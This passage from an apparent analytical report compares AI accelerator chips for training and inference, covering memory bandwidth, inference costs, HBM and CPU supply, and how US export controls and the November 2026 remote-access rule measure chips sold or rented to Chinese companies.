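| Google TPU 8i | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 10.1 (4-bit) | 294 | 1,152 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | 2.5 (8-bit) | 257 | 144 |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 1.2 (8-bit) | 4 | 256 |

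The Rubin figures come from Nvidia's specifications for its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, and the Trainium3 figures come from Amazon's launch announcement in December 2025. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the figures for Google's two chips. The current figure for Rubin's bandwidth is about 13% lower than the 22 TB/s reported early in 2026.

Google designed the TPU 8t for pre-training and the TPU 8i for serving users and generating text during post-training. The 8i has a third more memory and bandwidth than the 8t but can do a fifth less arithmetic per second. It also has three times as much SRAM, the small, very fast memory on the processor, so more of the KV cache can stay there.

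These differences are modest. The batch size at balance differs by a factor of 1.6 between Google's two chips, compared with a factor of eight between the H100 and the H20. Google's inference chip has almost the same balance as the H100, which companies used heavily for pre-training, while Rubin's balance is closer to that of Google's training chip. Vahdat also writes that both TPUs can run various workloads.

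The 8t and 8i differ more in how their chips are linked. In the 8t, each chip connects to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. With 1,024 chips arranged 8 by 8 by 16, a message may need up to 16 hops (4 + 4 + 8). This suits dense training, in which chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. In a mixture-of-experts model, however, any chip may have to send a token to any other. Google therefore linked the 8i's chips so that no message among 1,024 of them needs more than seven hops, which Gupta and Mugazambi say cuts delays by up to half in communication-heavy jobs.

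Google expects the 8i to give up to 80% more inference performance per dollar than its previous chip, Ironwood, and the 8t to give up to 2.7 times Ironwood's training performance per dollar. Customers couldn't yet check either claim in November 2026, when Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both chips as coming soon. It described the 8i as optimised for "inference and reinforcement learning", so Google markets its inference chip partly as a training chip.

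### Nvidia's deal with Groq

The Groq 3 LPU is much more specialised. Groq, a Californian start-up, designed chips that keep a model's weights in SRAM instead of HBM. Nvidia licensed the technology in a non-exclusive deal in December 2025, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026). *Nvidia Inference* (2026), a set of technical reading notes, puts the price at $20 billion and describes the deal as a licence plus the hiring of Groq's staff. Groq still operates and is installing the systems that Nvidia developed from its technology.

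Nvidia announced the first of these, Groq 3 LPX, in March 2026 and reported full production in August. Each rack contains 256 LPUs. One LPU has almost eight times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin chip but less than one five-hundredth of the memory capacity. DeepSeek-V3's 671 GB of weights would fit on three Rubin chips but take 1,342 LPUs, or more than five racks.

For large models, Nvidia therefore combines the two kinds of chip. According to Nvidia's technical description, Rubin chips run prefill and store the KV cache. At each layer during decode, they calculate attention and send a small intermediate result to the LPUs, which apply the feed-forward or expert weights and send the result back. This division keeps the cache, which grows with every user and every token, in the Rubin chips' larger memory. The LPUs hold weights that take up a fixed amount of space and are reused for every token.

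Nvidia also describes two simpler arrangements. For a small model, the Rubin chips can process the prompt and the LPUs can then handle all of decode. For a large model, the LPUs can run a small draft model that predicts several tokens ahead. The large model, running on the Rubin chips, checks these predictions in parallel and can confirm several tokens in one step.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested an LPX system running Gemma 4, a dense Google model with 31 billion parameters, in Nvidia's own data centre. One user received 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 input tokens and 3,382 with 10,000. Nvidia says today's most popular agent tools run at about 60 tokens per second.

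Memory bandwidth is no longer the limit at this speed. With 8-bit weights, 256 LPUs could read the whole model in less than a millionth of a second, but each token took about 290 millionths. Most of the remaining time probably goes to calculation and moving results between chips. Groq's design reduces the communication delay by scheduling every transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, so the system doesn't have to determine which chip may send data while the model is running.

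The test measures how fast the system can serve a single user with a fairly small model, but not what each token costs. Nvidia says LPX and Vera Rubin together produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as its earlier GB200 racks when serving a two-trillion-parameter model at 400 tokens per second per user. That figure is a projection, and it applies to a speed at which the older racks perform badly.

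### Which companies use which chips

Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Google trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs. Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, buying about 400,000 and renting the rest. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses TPUs mainly for training but also for inference.

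Anthropic also uses Amazon's chips for both training and inference. In October 2025 Amazon announced that its Project Rainier cluster had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, the generation before Trainium3, and that Anthropic was using it to build and run Claude. The cluster includes the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known AI data centre, with computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s.

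OpenAI relies mostly on Nvidia but has added a supplier for fast answers. In January 2026 it agreed to buy 750 megawatts of capacity from Cerebras, whose processor occupies a whole silicon wafer and has 44 GB of SRAM. The following month OpenAI released a small coding model that generates more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. SpaceXAI plans to build its future systems around Nvidia's Vera Rubin.

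These companies therefore use the same kinds of chips for most of their training and inference, and specialised chips for one part of that work. Supply of alternatives to Nvidia's chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

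### Can older and scattered chips keep up?

If memory bandwidth limits decoding, older chips should lose less of their value for inference than for training, because they have fallen further behind in arithmetic than in bandwidth. A Rubin chip has almost nine times the H100's 8-bit arithmetic throughput but less than six times its memory bandwidth. Separate requests also don't need to run at one large site, so an owner could use old clusters in many places to generate rollouts and synthetic data or to serve users.

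Ownership costs make this argument look stronger. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* estimates what a large cloud company pays per hour to own and run each chip: $1.17 for an H100, $1.22 for an H200, $1.86 for a GB200 and $2.31 for a GB300. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The GB200 and GB300 are from the next generation, Blackwell, and come in racks of 72. Each dollar of hourly cost buys 2.9 TB/s of memory bandwidth with H100s, 3.9 with H200s, 4.3 with GB200s and 3.5 with GB300s. If bandwidth were all that mattered, the H200 would be cheaper to use than the GB300.

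Measured costs are very different. SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark, InferenceX, that tests open models on many chips. Two of its comparisons, *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* and *DeepSeek R1 — GB300 NVL72 vs H200 Performance per Dollar*, give these costs per million tokens:

| Chips | Tokens per second per user | Older chip | Newer rack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
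| H100 and GB200 | 54 | $0.59 | $0.082 | 7 |
| H100 and GB200 | 77 | $1.45 | $0.091 | 16 |
| H100 and GB200 | 100 | $2.18 | $0.11 | 20 |
| H200 and GB300 | 59 | $0.81 | $0.18 | 4.5 |
| H200 and GB300 | 98 | $2.23 | $0.28 | 8 |
| H200 and GB300 | 136 | $8.57 | $1.06 | 8 |

The two comparisons use prompts of different lengths, so their costs aren't comparable. Both comparisons may also exaggerate the newer racks' advantage. When a system runs prefill and decode on separate chips, SemiAnalysis calculates per-chip figures by dividing by the number of chips in one of those groups instead of the total, and warns that this makes comparisons with ordinary systems unequal. But only a very large correction would bring the H100 level with the GB200.

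Most of the gap probably comes from the links. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, and a large batch uses nearly all its experts. If sixteen H100s share the 8-bit weights, each has to read 42 GB per step, which takes 12.5 milliseconds. In a rack of 72 GB200s, each chip reads 9.3 GB, which takes 1.2 milliseconds. At 100 tokens per second, a user needs one every 10 milliseconds, so the H100s can't read the whole model in time unless they produce several tokens per step. Otherwise, the operator has to use a batch so small that many experts stay idle. In SemiAnalysis's test, the H100 system served about 95 requests at once at the lowest speed, enough to use about 95% of a layer's experts, and 16 at the highest, which use about 40%.

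An owner could spread the model over more H100s, but chips in different eight-chip servers would have to communicate over slower links. Very large models have to be split this way. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights alone would fill at least 18 H100s even at 4 bits per parameter. Quilici and colleagues found that Hopper chips ran the model poorly, partly because hardly anyone had tuned the software for them. Old chips lose value when programmers stop writing software for them, regardless of their bandwidth.

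Quilici and colleagues also found cases that favour older or simpler hardware. The H200 was competitive with the newer B200 per dollar when running DeepSeek V4 Pro for few simultaneous users, but it fell behind with more users because it ran out of memory for their caches. On MiniMax M3, a model with 432 billion parameters, ordinary servers with B200 or B300 chips gave more tokens per dollar than the 72-chip racks, whose software did not yet make good use of all 72 chips together. The rack's advantage depends on having a model large enough to need it and software that can use it.

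Newer Nvidia chips also don't always beat their competitors. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan compared Ironwood, Google's general-purpose TPU, with the B200 on Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters. At 100 tokens per second per user, Ironwood cost about $0.18 per million tokens, against $0.22 for the B200. Nvidia still leads when models use 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood doesn't support, and when separate chips handle prefill and decode.

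The purchase price of an old chip is already spent, so whether to keep using it depends on what it costs to run. If an H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs 11 cents an hour, about a tenth of the full ownership cost. Counting only electricity, the H100's tokens cost about 6 cents per million at the lowest speed in the table, less than the GB200's full cost of 8 cents. At the highest speed, they cost about 21 cents, almost twice the GB200's full cost of 11 cents. An owner with spare power should therefore keep old chips running on work that can wait.

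Owners often lack enough power, which Vahdat calls a binding constraint alongside chip supply. By Nvidia's figures, a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 Rubin chips. The same site could run about 71,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. Replacing those H100s with the Rubin chips would give the site five times the 8-bit arithmetic throughput and more than three times the memory bandwidth on the same power, before any gain from better links.

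Measured differences per watt are larger but vary widely. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* cites InferenceX results in which GB300 racks produced up to 25 times as many tokens per watt as Hopper on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but up to 10 times as many on Kimi K2.6. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) measured Vera Rubin at 5.4 times the GB200's output per megawatt on DeepSeek R1. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that Vera Rubin produced up to 30 times as much per watt as the newer GB300 on AgentX's programming sessions. Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) notes that a cluster's output can vary greatly with how its operator configures and uses it. The smaller multiples are safer guides to a typical gain, since Nvidia's figures are the best points on each curve.

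Scattered clusters remain useful for the inference done during training, as Cursor showed when it generated rollouts in several regions. But each site needs enough chips to hold the whole model, with fast links between them. Much of the world's capacity also belongs to a few large companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

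Older chips are therefore nearly as good for models that fit comfortably on one server, for bulk work that can wait, and for owners with spare power, but not for running the largest mixture-of-experts models at the speeds users and agents need. Frontier companies most want to run those large models, including for rollouts.

### HBM, packaging and the memory shortage

Every chip in the table except the LPU uses HBM. Three companies make nearly all of this stacked memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Another company, usually the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, then mounts the stacks and the processor side by side on a base with very fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of memory, packaging or processors can delay the finished chip.

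Inference increases the need for memory faster than the need for arithmetic. *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (ServeTheHome, 2026) reports that Google's training chip, the 8t, has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and its inference chip, the 8i, has eight. The 8i has 1.7 times as much HBM per unit of arithmetic as the 8t. If companies move computing power from pre-training to inference, and buy chips to match, they will need more HBM for the same total arithmetic.

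The 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt site contain about 11.5 million gigabytes of HBM, or 320,000 stacks of the size Google uses. Micron has estimated that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary DDR5 memory. The wafers used for that HBM could therefore have made enough DDR5 for about 2.2 million laptops with 16 GB each.

By December 2025 Micron had agreed on prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026. It expected the HBM market to grow from about $35 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028. That month it announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply larger customers.

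Conventional memory then also became scarce. In January 2026, the market researcher TrendForce forecast that its contract prices would rise 55–60% in a single quarter, and in February it raised the forecast to 90–95%. High prices for conventional memory give manufacturers less reason to convert more production to HBM, so the two shortages can prolong each other. In June, eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) described growing memory and packaging bottlenecks that affected companies' access to GPUs and the price of cloud computing.

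LPUs avoid the HBM bottleneck because they use SRAM built into the processor. Nvidia can therefore sell more inference capacity without waiting for more HBM. But this reduces the need for HBM only partly, since large models still need Rubin chips, which use HBM, for prefill and the KV cache. Each LPX rack also contains 12 TB of ordinary DDR5 memory, according to Nvidia, and DDR5 was scarce too.

### Ordinary processors for agents

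Agents also increase demand for CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most of their sandboxes. If too few CPUs are available, agents wait longer for their tools.

By Epoch AI's model, one rack of 72 Blackwell chips can run about 3,600 agents writing at once when each request has 25,000 input tokens. If another agent is using a tool for each one that is writing, and each tool uses one processor core, the tools need roughly 3,600 cores. That is more than the 3,168 cores in a Vera Rubin rack's 36 CPUs. Some of those cores already manage the AI chips, and the Vera Rubin rack can serve more agents than the Blackwell one, so it would need even more cores for tools.

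Suppliers have responded with more CPUs. Nvidia now sells separate racks of its Vera CPUs, which SpaceXAI plans to use for agents' tool calls, code execution and simulation. Google doubled the number of CPUs per server for its new TPUs. In July, Lee reported in *AI shift to inference boosts CPU server demand across the supply chain* (2026) that the move to inference was widening demand beyond AI chips. CPUs also need their own memory, and Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt site allows for up to 30 million gigabytes of it, more than twice the amount of HBM.

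CPUs are less of an obstacle to frontier development than HBM, because more companies make them and tools can run on machines outside the AI cluster. But they limit how much a developer gains from adding AI chips alone. In reinforcement learning for agents, a developer that doubles its generating capacity also needs nearly twice as many CPU-based sandboxes to use that capacity fully.

### Is there a separate class of inference chips?

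Only the SRAM designs are clearly a separate class of inference chip. An LPU has too little memory to be practical for pre-training a large model, and it depends on GPUs even to run one. The TPU 8i is a less specialized design, a general chip with extra memory and faster communication. The H20 looks like an inference chip mainly because Nvidia reduced its arithmetic throughput to comply with export rules. A company free to choose would be unlikely to want an H200 with most of its arithmetic throughput removed.

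For most frontier work, the same chips are best for both training and inference. Nvidia projects that Vera Rubin will train a mixture-of-experts model with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell racks need, and cut the cost per token to a tenth. These figures come from the seller, but Ibarra, Shan and Nishball found a fivefold gain per dollar in early tests. Large memory and fast links help with both training and inference, and prefill and the model updates in reinforcement learning use the same arithmetic as pre-training.

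This weakens the claim that the shift to inference gives special importance to chips like the H20. The shift makes memory and links more valuable relative to arithmetic, but a frontier company gets more of all three from a Rubin rack. The claim is stronger for a company that can't buy the best chips. It can still generate rollouts and reasoning traces at a reasonable cost on hardware with good memory and weak arithmetic, provided the model's attention design suits the chip. For pre-training, it would need other chips or much more time.

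Very fast decoding could eventually speed up training too. A rollout of 100,000 tokens takes about 28 minutes at 60 tokens per second and 29 seconds at the speed LPX reached with Gemma 4. When a training step has to wait for its slowest rollout, a developer could shorten the step by running the longest rollouts on chips like LPX. So far, Nvidia presents LPX as a product for users and agents. Its benefit for training would depend on how well it runs much larger models.

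## Export controls: which chip properties the rules count

Under US export rules, a few of a chip's specifications determine whether a company needs a licence to sell it to China. The rules of 2022 and 2023 left out memory bandwidth, which often limits the speed of text generation, so Nvidia could sell the H20 legally. A rule of January 2026 limited memory bandwidth, but the limit was high enough to allow a much better chip. The rule on rented chips that followed in November counts only arithmetic.

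### Arithmetic, link speed and performance density

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), set the first general limits on AI chips. Exporters needed a licence for any chip that reached both an arithmetic rate of 4,800, measured in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, and a total of 600 GB/s of data transfer to and from other chips. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, reached 4,992 and 600 GB/s, so it was just inside the controls. BIS would normally refuse a licence for China.

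The link threshold excluded transfers to volatile memory, such as HBM, so a chip could have memory of any speed. That is reasonable for a rule about large training clusters, which depend on arithmetic and on links between chips. But BIS gave broader reasons at the time, including nuclear weapons modelling, military decision-making and surveillance.

Nvidia complied in March 2023 by announcing the H800, a version of the H100 with links slowed to below 600 GB/s. Chinese companies could buy it for nearly seven months, according to IFP, and DeepSeek used H800s to train both V3 and R1.

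In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed altogether, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* announced. It kept the arithmetic measure, renamed total processing performance (TPP), and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. Without the second measure, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones that had the same combined power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set these thresholds for data-centre chips:

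| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |

By then BIS was explicitly aiming at training. In the heading above these thresholds, it said their purpose was to make sure the rule controls chips "for AI training", and it explained that it had found uncontrolled chips with nearly the same training capability as controlled ones.

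BIS also asked for comments on an exemption that would have covered products containing up to, for example, 256 AI chips if hardware limited their communication with the outside to 1 GB/s in at least one direction. An owner couldn't join many such groups into one pre-training cluster, but each group could still hold a very large model and generate text at full speed, because text takes up so little data. Each group could also generate rollouts, since weight updates like Cursor's, which were a few gigabytes each when compressed, would arrive within seconds.

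### How the H20 passed

A chip's TPP is its peak rate at a given bit length, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by that bit length. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,832. At 16 bits it performs half as many operations, so the product is the same. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368. Performance density is TPP divided by the processor's area, which is 814 square millimetres for both chips, so the H100 has a performance density of 19.4 and the H20 has one of 2.9.

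The H20 was therefore just below both limits above which an exporter would have had even to notify BIS. It would have reached the TPP limit of 2,400 with 1.4% more arithmetic performance, and the density limit of 3.2 with 10% more. The rules did not count its memory bandwidth, which was higher than the H100's, or its 900 GB/s links, which were 50% faster than the 2022 limit.

The performance density limit didn't restrict the H20 because performance density is another measure of arithmetic. The limit helps restrict small, efficient chips, but the H20 is a large processor with most of its arithmetic capacity turned off.

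### IFP's case against the H20

By April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. At about $12,000 per chip, IFP estimated that this was 1.3 million chips, more than the roughly one million it believed were already in China. Its analysts wanted BIS to stop the shipments immediately and then change the rules. They argued that inference had become part of building models, and they also made a legal argument and one about supply.

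The legal argument rested on a separate rule that forbids exporting chips to China for use in a supercomputer, even if the chips are less advanced. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 200 quadrillion single-precision operations a second in a space of up to 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that speed in about 15,300 cubic feet. To comply, the buyers would have had to divide their order among at least 494 separate clusters, although AI companies usually prefer large ones. The figure of 2,700 assumes that a shortened 32-bit format counts as single precision. At the H20's ordinary 32-bit rate, the limit is about 4,500 chips, and the buyers would still have needed almost 300 clusters.

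IFP also thought Tencent had probably built such a supercomputer already. Tencent's published instructions for its Hunyuan-Large model mention H20s, though only for fine-tuning. If Tencent had also used H20s for all of the training, fewer than 2,700 of them would have taken four to nine months, which makes a larger cluster likely but doesn't prove that Tencent had one.

IFP argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it could make, so factory capacity reserved for H20s could instead produce better chips for American customers. This holds for future production, but not for H20s that Nvidia had already finished. Nvidia took a charge of several billion dollars on the H20 after the government stopped the sales.

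For the longer term, IFP proposed two ways of controlling chips like the H20:

- **Control the packaged memory.** BIS had restricted sales of HBM as a separate component since December 2024. It could extend this to any data-centre chip with the same HBM already attached.
- **Count memory bandwidth.** BIS could add it to TPP and performance density as a third measure.

The first proposal reuses existing definitions, so BIS could adopt it quickly, and a company couldn't avoid it by reducing a chip's arithmetic performance. But it would treat a weak processor with one stack of memory the same as one with eight. It would also miss chips that store model weights in SRAM, such as Groq's.

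A bandwidth limit is easier to adjust. BIS could have set it between 2 and 4 TB/s to catch the H20 but not gaming cards, since even Nvidia's RTX 5090 has only about 1.8 TB/s. But buyers could get around such a limit by using more chips with less bandwidth each, a weakness BIS had just fixed in its arithmetic limit. For inference, this works until the links between the chips become the bottleneck, so a good rule would probably also have to count link speed, which BIS had dropped in 2023.

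### The case for selling

Nvidia and its supporters argued that bans would hurt the United States more than China. Commenters had already made part of this argument to BIS after the 2022 rule. One wrote that American companies stay ahead of foreign competitors by reinvesting revenue from China in research. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones.

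Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, emphasised software. A chip is much less useful without programs tuned for it, as the poor results of older Nvidia chips on Kimi K3 show. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, which run well on American chips everywhere as long as the companies' engineers work on Nvidia hardware. If those engineers can buy only Huawei's chips, they have to write the software those chips lack themselves. Huawei then gains a home market, the income to improve its next chip and a product it can sell abroad. A ban meant to slow China for a few years could therefore help create a competitor that ends the American lead.

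The technical evidence also supports this side. The H20's advantage over the H100 disappears when processing prompts, running large batches or using DeepSeek's form of attention, so it was much less capable than IFP's unqualified figure suggested. A ban on shipments also left Chinese companies free to rent better chips abroad. Much of their inference serves ordinary customers, and the security argument for restricting that use is weak.

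In 2023, BIS told commenters that it agreed trade with China was important and shared their concern about controls that other countries don't match. But it said that China's policy of merging civilian and military technology made it hard to tell which sales would remain civilian, and that economic concerns could not stop it from acting.

A central question in the dispute is how quickly Chinese chips could replace the H20. IFP cited reports that Huawei's best chip, the 910C, had about 60% of the H100's inference performance, and estimated that Huawei had parts for about a million 910Cs. Many of those parts came from Taiwan through shell companies, and Huawei could not easily replace them. By IFP's figures, a million 910Cs would match 600,000 H100s, while 1.3 million H20s, at 1.2 times the H100's speed, would match 1.6 million H100s. Huawei could therefore have made a one-time replacement of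 less than 40% of the H20 order.

So the claim that rivals would fill the gap is unconvincing for 2025. The software argument is harder to answer because it holds even if Huawei can't fill the gap immediately. A shortage may even give Chinese engineers more reason to make Huawei's chips work. An extra million chips for China is a large concession if the next two or three years of AI development matter most, but the growth of Huawei's software may matter more if the competition lasts for decades.

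### From the H20 letter to the H200 rule

Shortly after IFP published its case, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20 because of the risk that buyers would use it in a supercomputer. According to Nvidia, the requirement also covered its other chips that matched the H20's memory or link bandwidth. The government had begun to count these properties, but through a letter to one company instead of a general rule.

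In July 2025 the US government changed course and told Nvidia it would grant licences to sell the H20 in China. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. On 8 December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, with 25% going to the United States, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried this out through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s still need a licence for export from the United States to China, but BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The table below compares five chips with the two limits. AMD's MI325X is the other chip that BIS names as an example,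 and the B200 belongs to Nvidia's next generation.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 GB/s | yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | no |

The H200 uses the same processor as the H100 with newer memory, so its TPP is identical. That TPP is more than three times the 2023 licence threshold, so BIS would previously have almost certainly refused a licence. The H200 is about a quarter below both limits in the new policy. Those limits are just above the MI325X's specifications, which suggests that BIS chose them to fit particular products rather than to mark a technical boundary between training and inference.

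BIS had adopted the measure IFP proposed, but in a rule that loosened the controls. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's arithmetic throughput and 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. It lacks the H20's weaknesses, and companies can use it for pre-training. It is better than the H20 for Chinese developers at every stage of their work.

The memory limit makes no difference for the B200, which already exceeds the TPP limit. For a chip with modest arithmetic performance and very fast memory, it would matter, but only in how BIS reviews an application, because TPP and performance density still determine whether the general chip controls apply. A chip with the H20's arithmetic performance and Rubin's 19.2 TB/s of bandwidth would be below all the 2023 thresholds. BIS would need another letter or a new rule to stop another company from selling one.

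The January rule also caps an exporter's total shipments of a chip to China at half the amount it has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must show that the sales won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. According to Covington, the testing also lets the government collect its 25%. Chips made abroad have to enter the United States for the tests, and a proclamation of 14 January put a 25% tariff on such imports.

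Some conditions cover how customers use the chips. Exporters must list any foreign cloud customers in China and seven other places. A cloud provider that receives the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application. BIS sets no similar condition for generated text, so a customer could use licensed chips to produce training data and give it to another company. BIS treats weights as the valuable product, which fits pre-training better than synthetic data.

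A licence from BIS also doesn't guarantee a sale. Covington notes January reports that the Chinese government had told companies it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

All these rules governed the movement of chips. In a January 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, BIS had concluded that export rules did not cover the sale of computing power over a network. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully import, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

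Chips can be rented for training too, but renting suits inference better. Pre-training requires moving an enormous dataset to the rented chips, while inference requires copying the weights there once and then exchanging only text. In Epoch AI's model, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6 for agents generates about 125,000 tokens a second. At four bytes a token, that is half a megabyte a second, which an ordinary home internet connection can carry. The buyer can use the text as answers, rollouts or training data without bringing the chips into China.

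The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed on 16 November 2026 narrows this route. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipments. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, who had by then left Nvidia.

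According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is Chinese, and companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s at 15,832 TPP each.

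The requirement also applies to owners who bought chips for another purpose and later begin to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS also began to require licences to export these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. According to Morrison Foerster, sales there to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports them.

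BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that share resources and balance work between them as one system. This should stop an operator from splitting one large service into small parts. It is less clear what happens if a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of several unrelated providers and distributes the requests itself. Cursor's reinforcement learning worked in this kind of loose arrangement, although pre-training could not.

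### What 12,000,000 TPP measures

The threshold restricts pre-training much more than later stages. It allows at most 757 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. DeepSeek used about 2.7 million H800-hours to pre-train V3, which would take about five months on 757 chips. The whole R1 project used 147,000 H800-hours, which would take eight days. A company could therefore rent enough computing power for R1's reinforcement learning and data generation from a single data centre without anyone needing a licence.

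TPP is also an unreliable measure of how much text the chips can generate. The next table shows how many chips of each kind it takes to reach the threshold, and their combined memory bandwidth. Rubin's TPP is based on its 8-bit arithmetic rate, and the LPU's bandwidth figure is for its on-chip SRAM.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Combined memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 2,500 TB/s |
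| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 3,600 TB/s |
| Nvidia GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | 2,400 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 86 | 1,600 TB/s |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | 9,600 | 1,250 | 190,000 TB/s |
| Nvidia H20, if it counted | 2,368 | 5,068 | 20,000 TB/s |

The November rule may not apply to H20s at all. Morrison Foerster lists the covered chips as those in the two main categories of advanced AI hardware, and IFP places the H20 in a lower category because of its low TPP. If both are right, a data centre could use H20s to offer Chinese customers any amount of memory bandwidth without reaching the threshold. Even if the H20 counted, a data centre could offer them eight times as much memory bandwidth with H20s as with H100s before reaching it.

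Replacing TPP with memory bandwidth wouldn't solve the problem. At the threshold, 300 GB200s have slightly less combined bandwidth than 758 H100s, but the costs per token and per chip-hour in SemiAnalysis's DeepSeek R1 tests imply that the GB200s generate between 4.5 and 12 times as many tokens. SemiAnalysis's way of counting chips may exaggerate the difference, but faster links between chips probably explain most of it. By Epoch AI's figures, 300 Blackwell chips could run about 15,000 agents at once on Kimi K2.6.

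No single number from a specification sheet can therefore represent inference capacity. A measured rate of tokens per second on a standard model would represent it better, but the rate would change with every software update and with the choice of model. A seller can calculate TPP before the sale, and an official can check it. BIS could keep these advantages by setting separate limits for arithmetic, memory bandwidth and links, and requiring a licence when a data centre exceeds any of them. This would also bring more data centres that run ordinary cloud services under the rules, and BIS would have to decide whether the extra coverage justified the burden on their operators.

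### Thresholds on training compute

Some rules apply to models based on the total number of operations used to train them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from January 2025, would have placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights.

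The EU's AI Act still presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. At 40% utilisation, 757 H100s would need a little over a year to perform that many operations.

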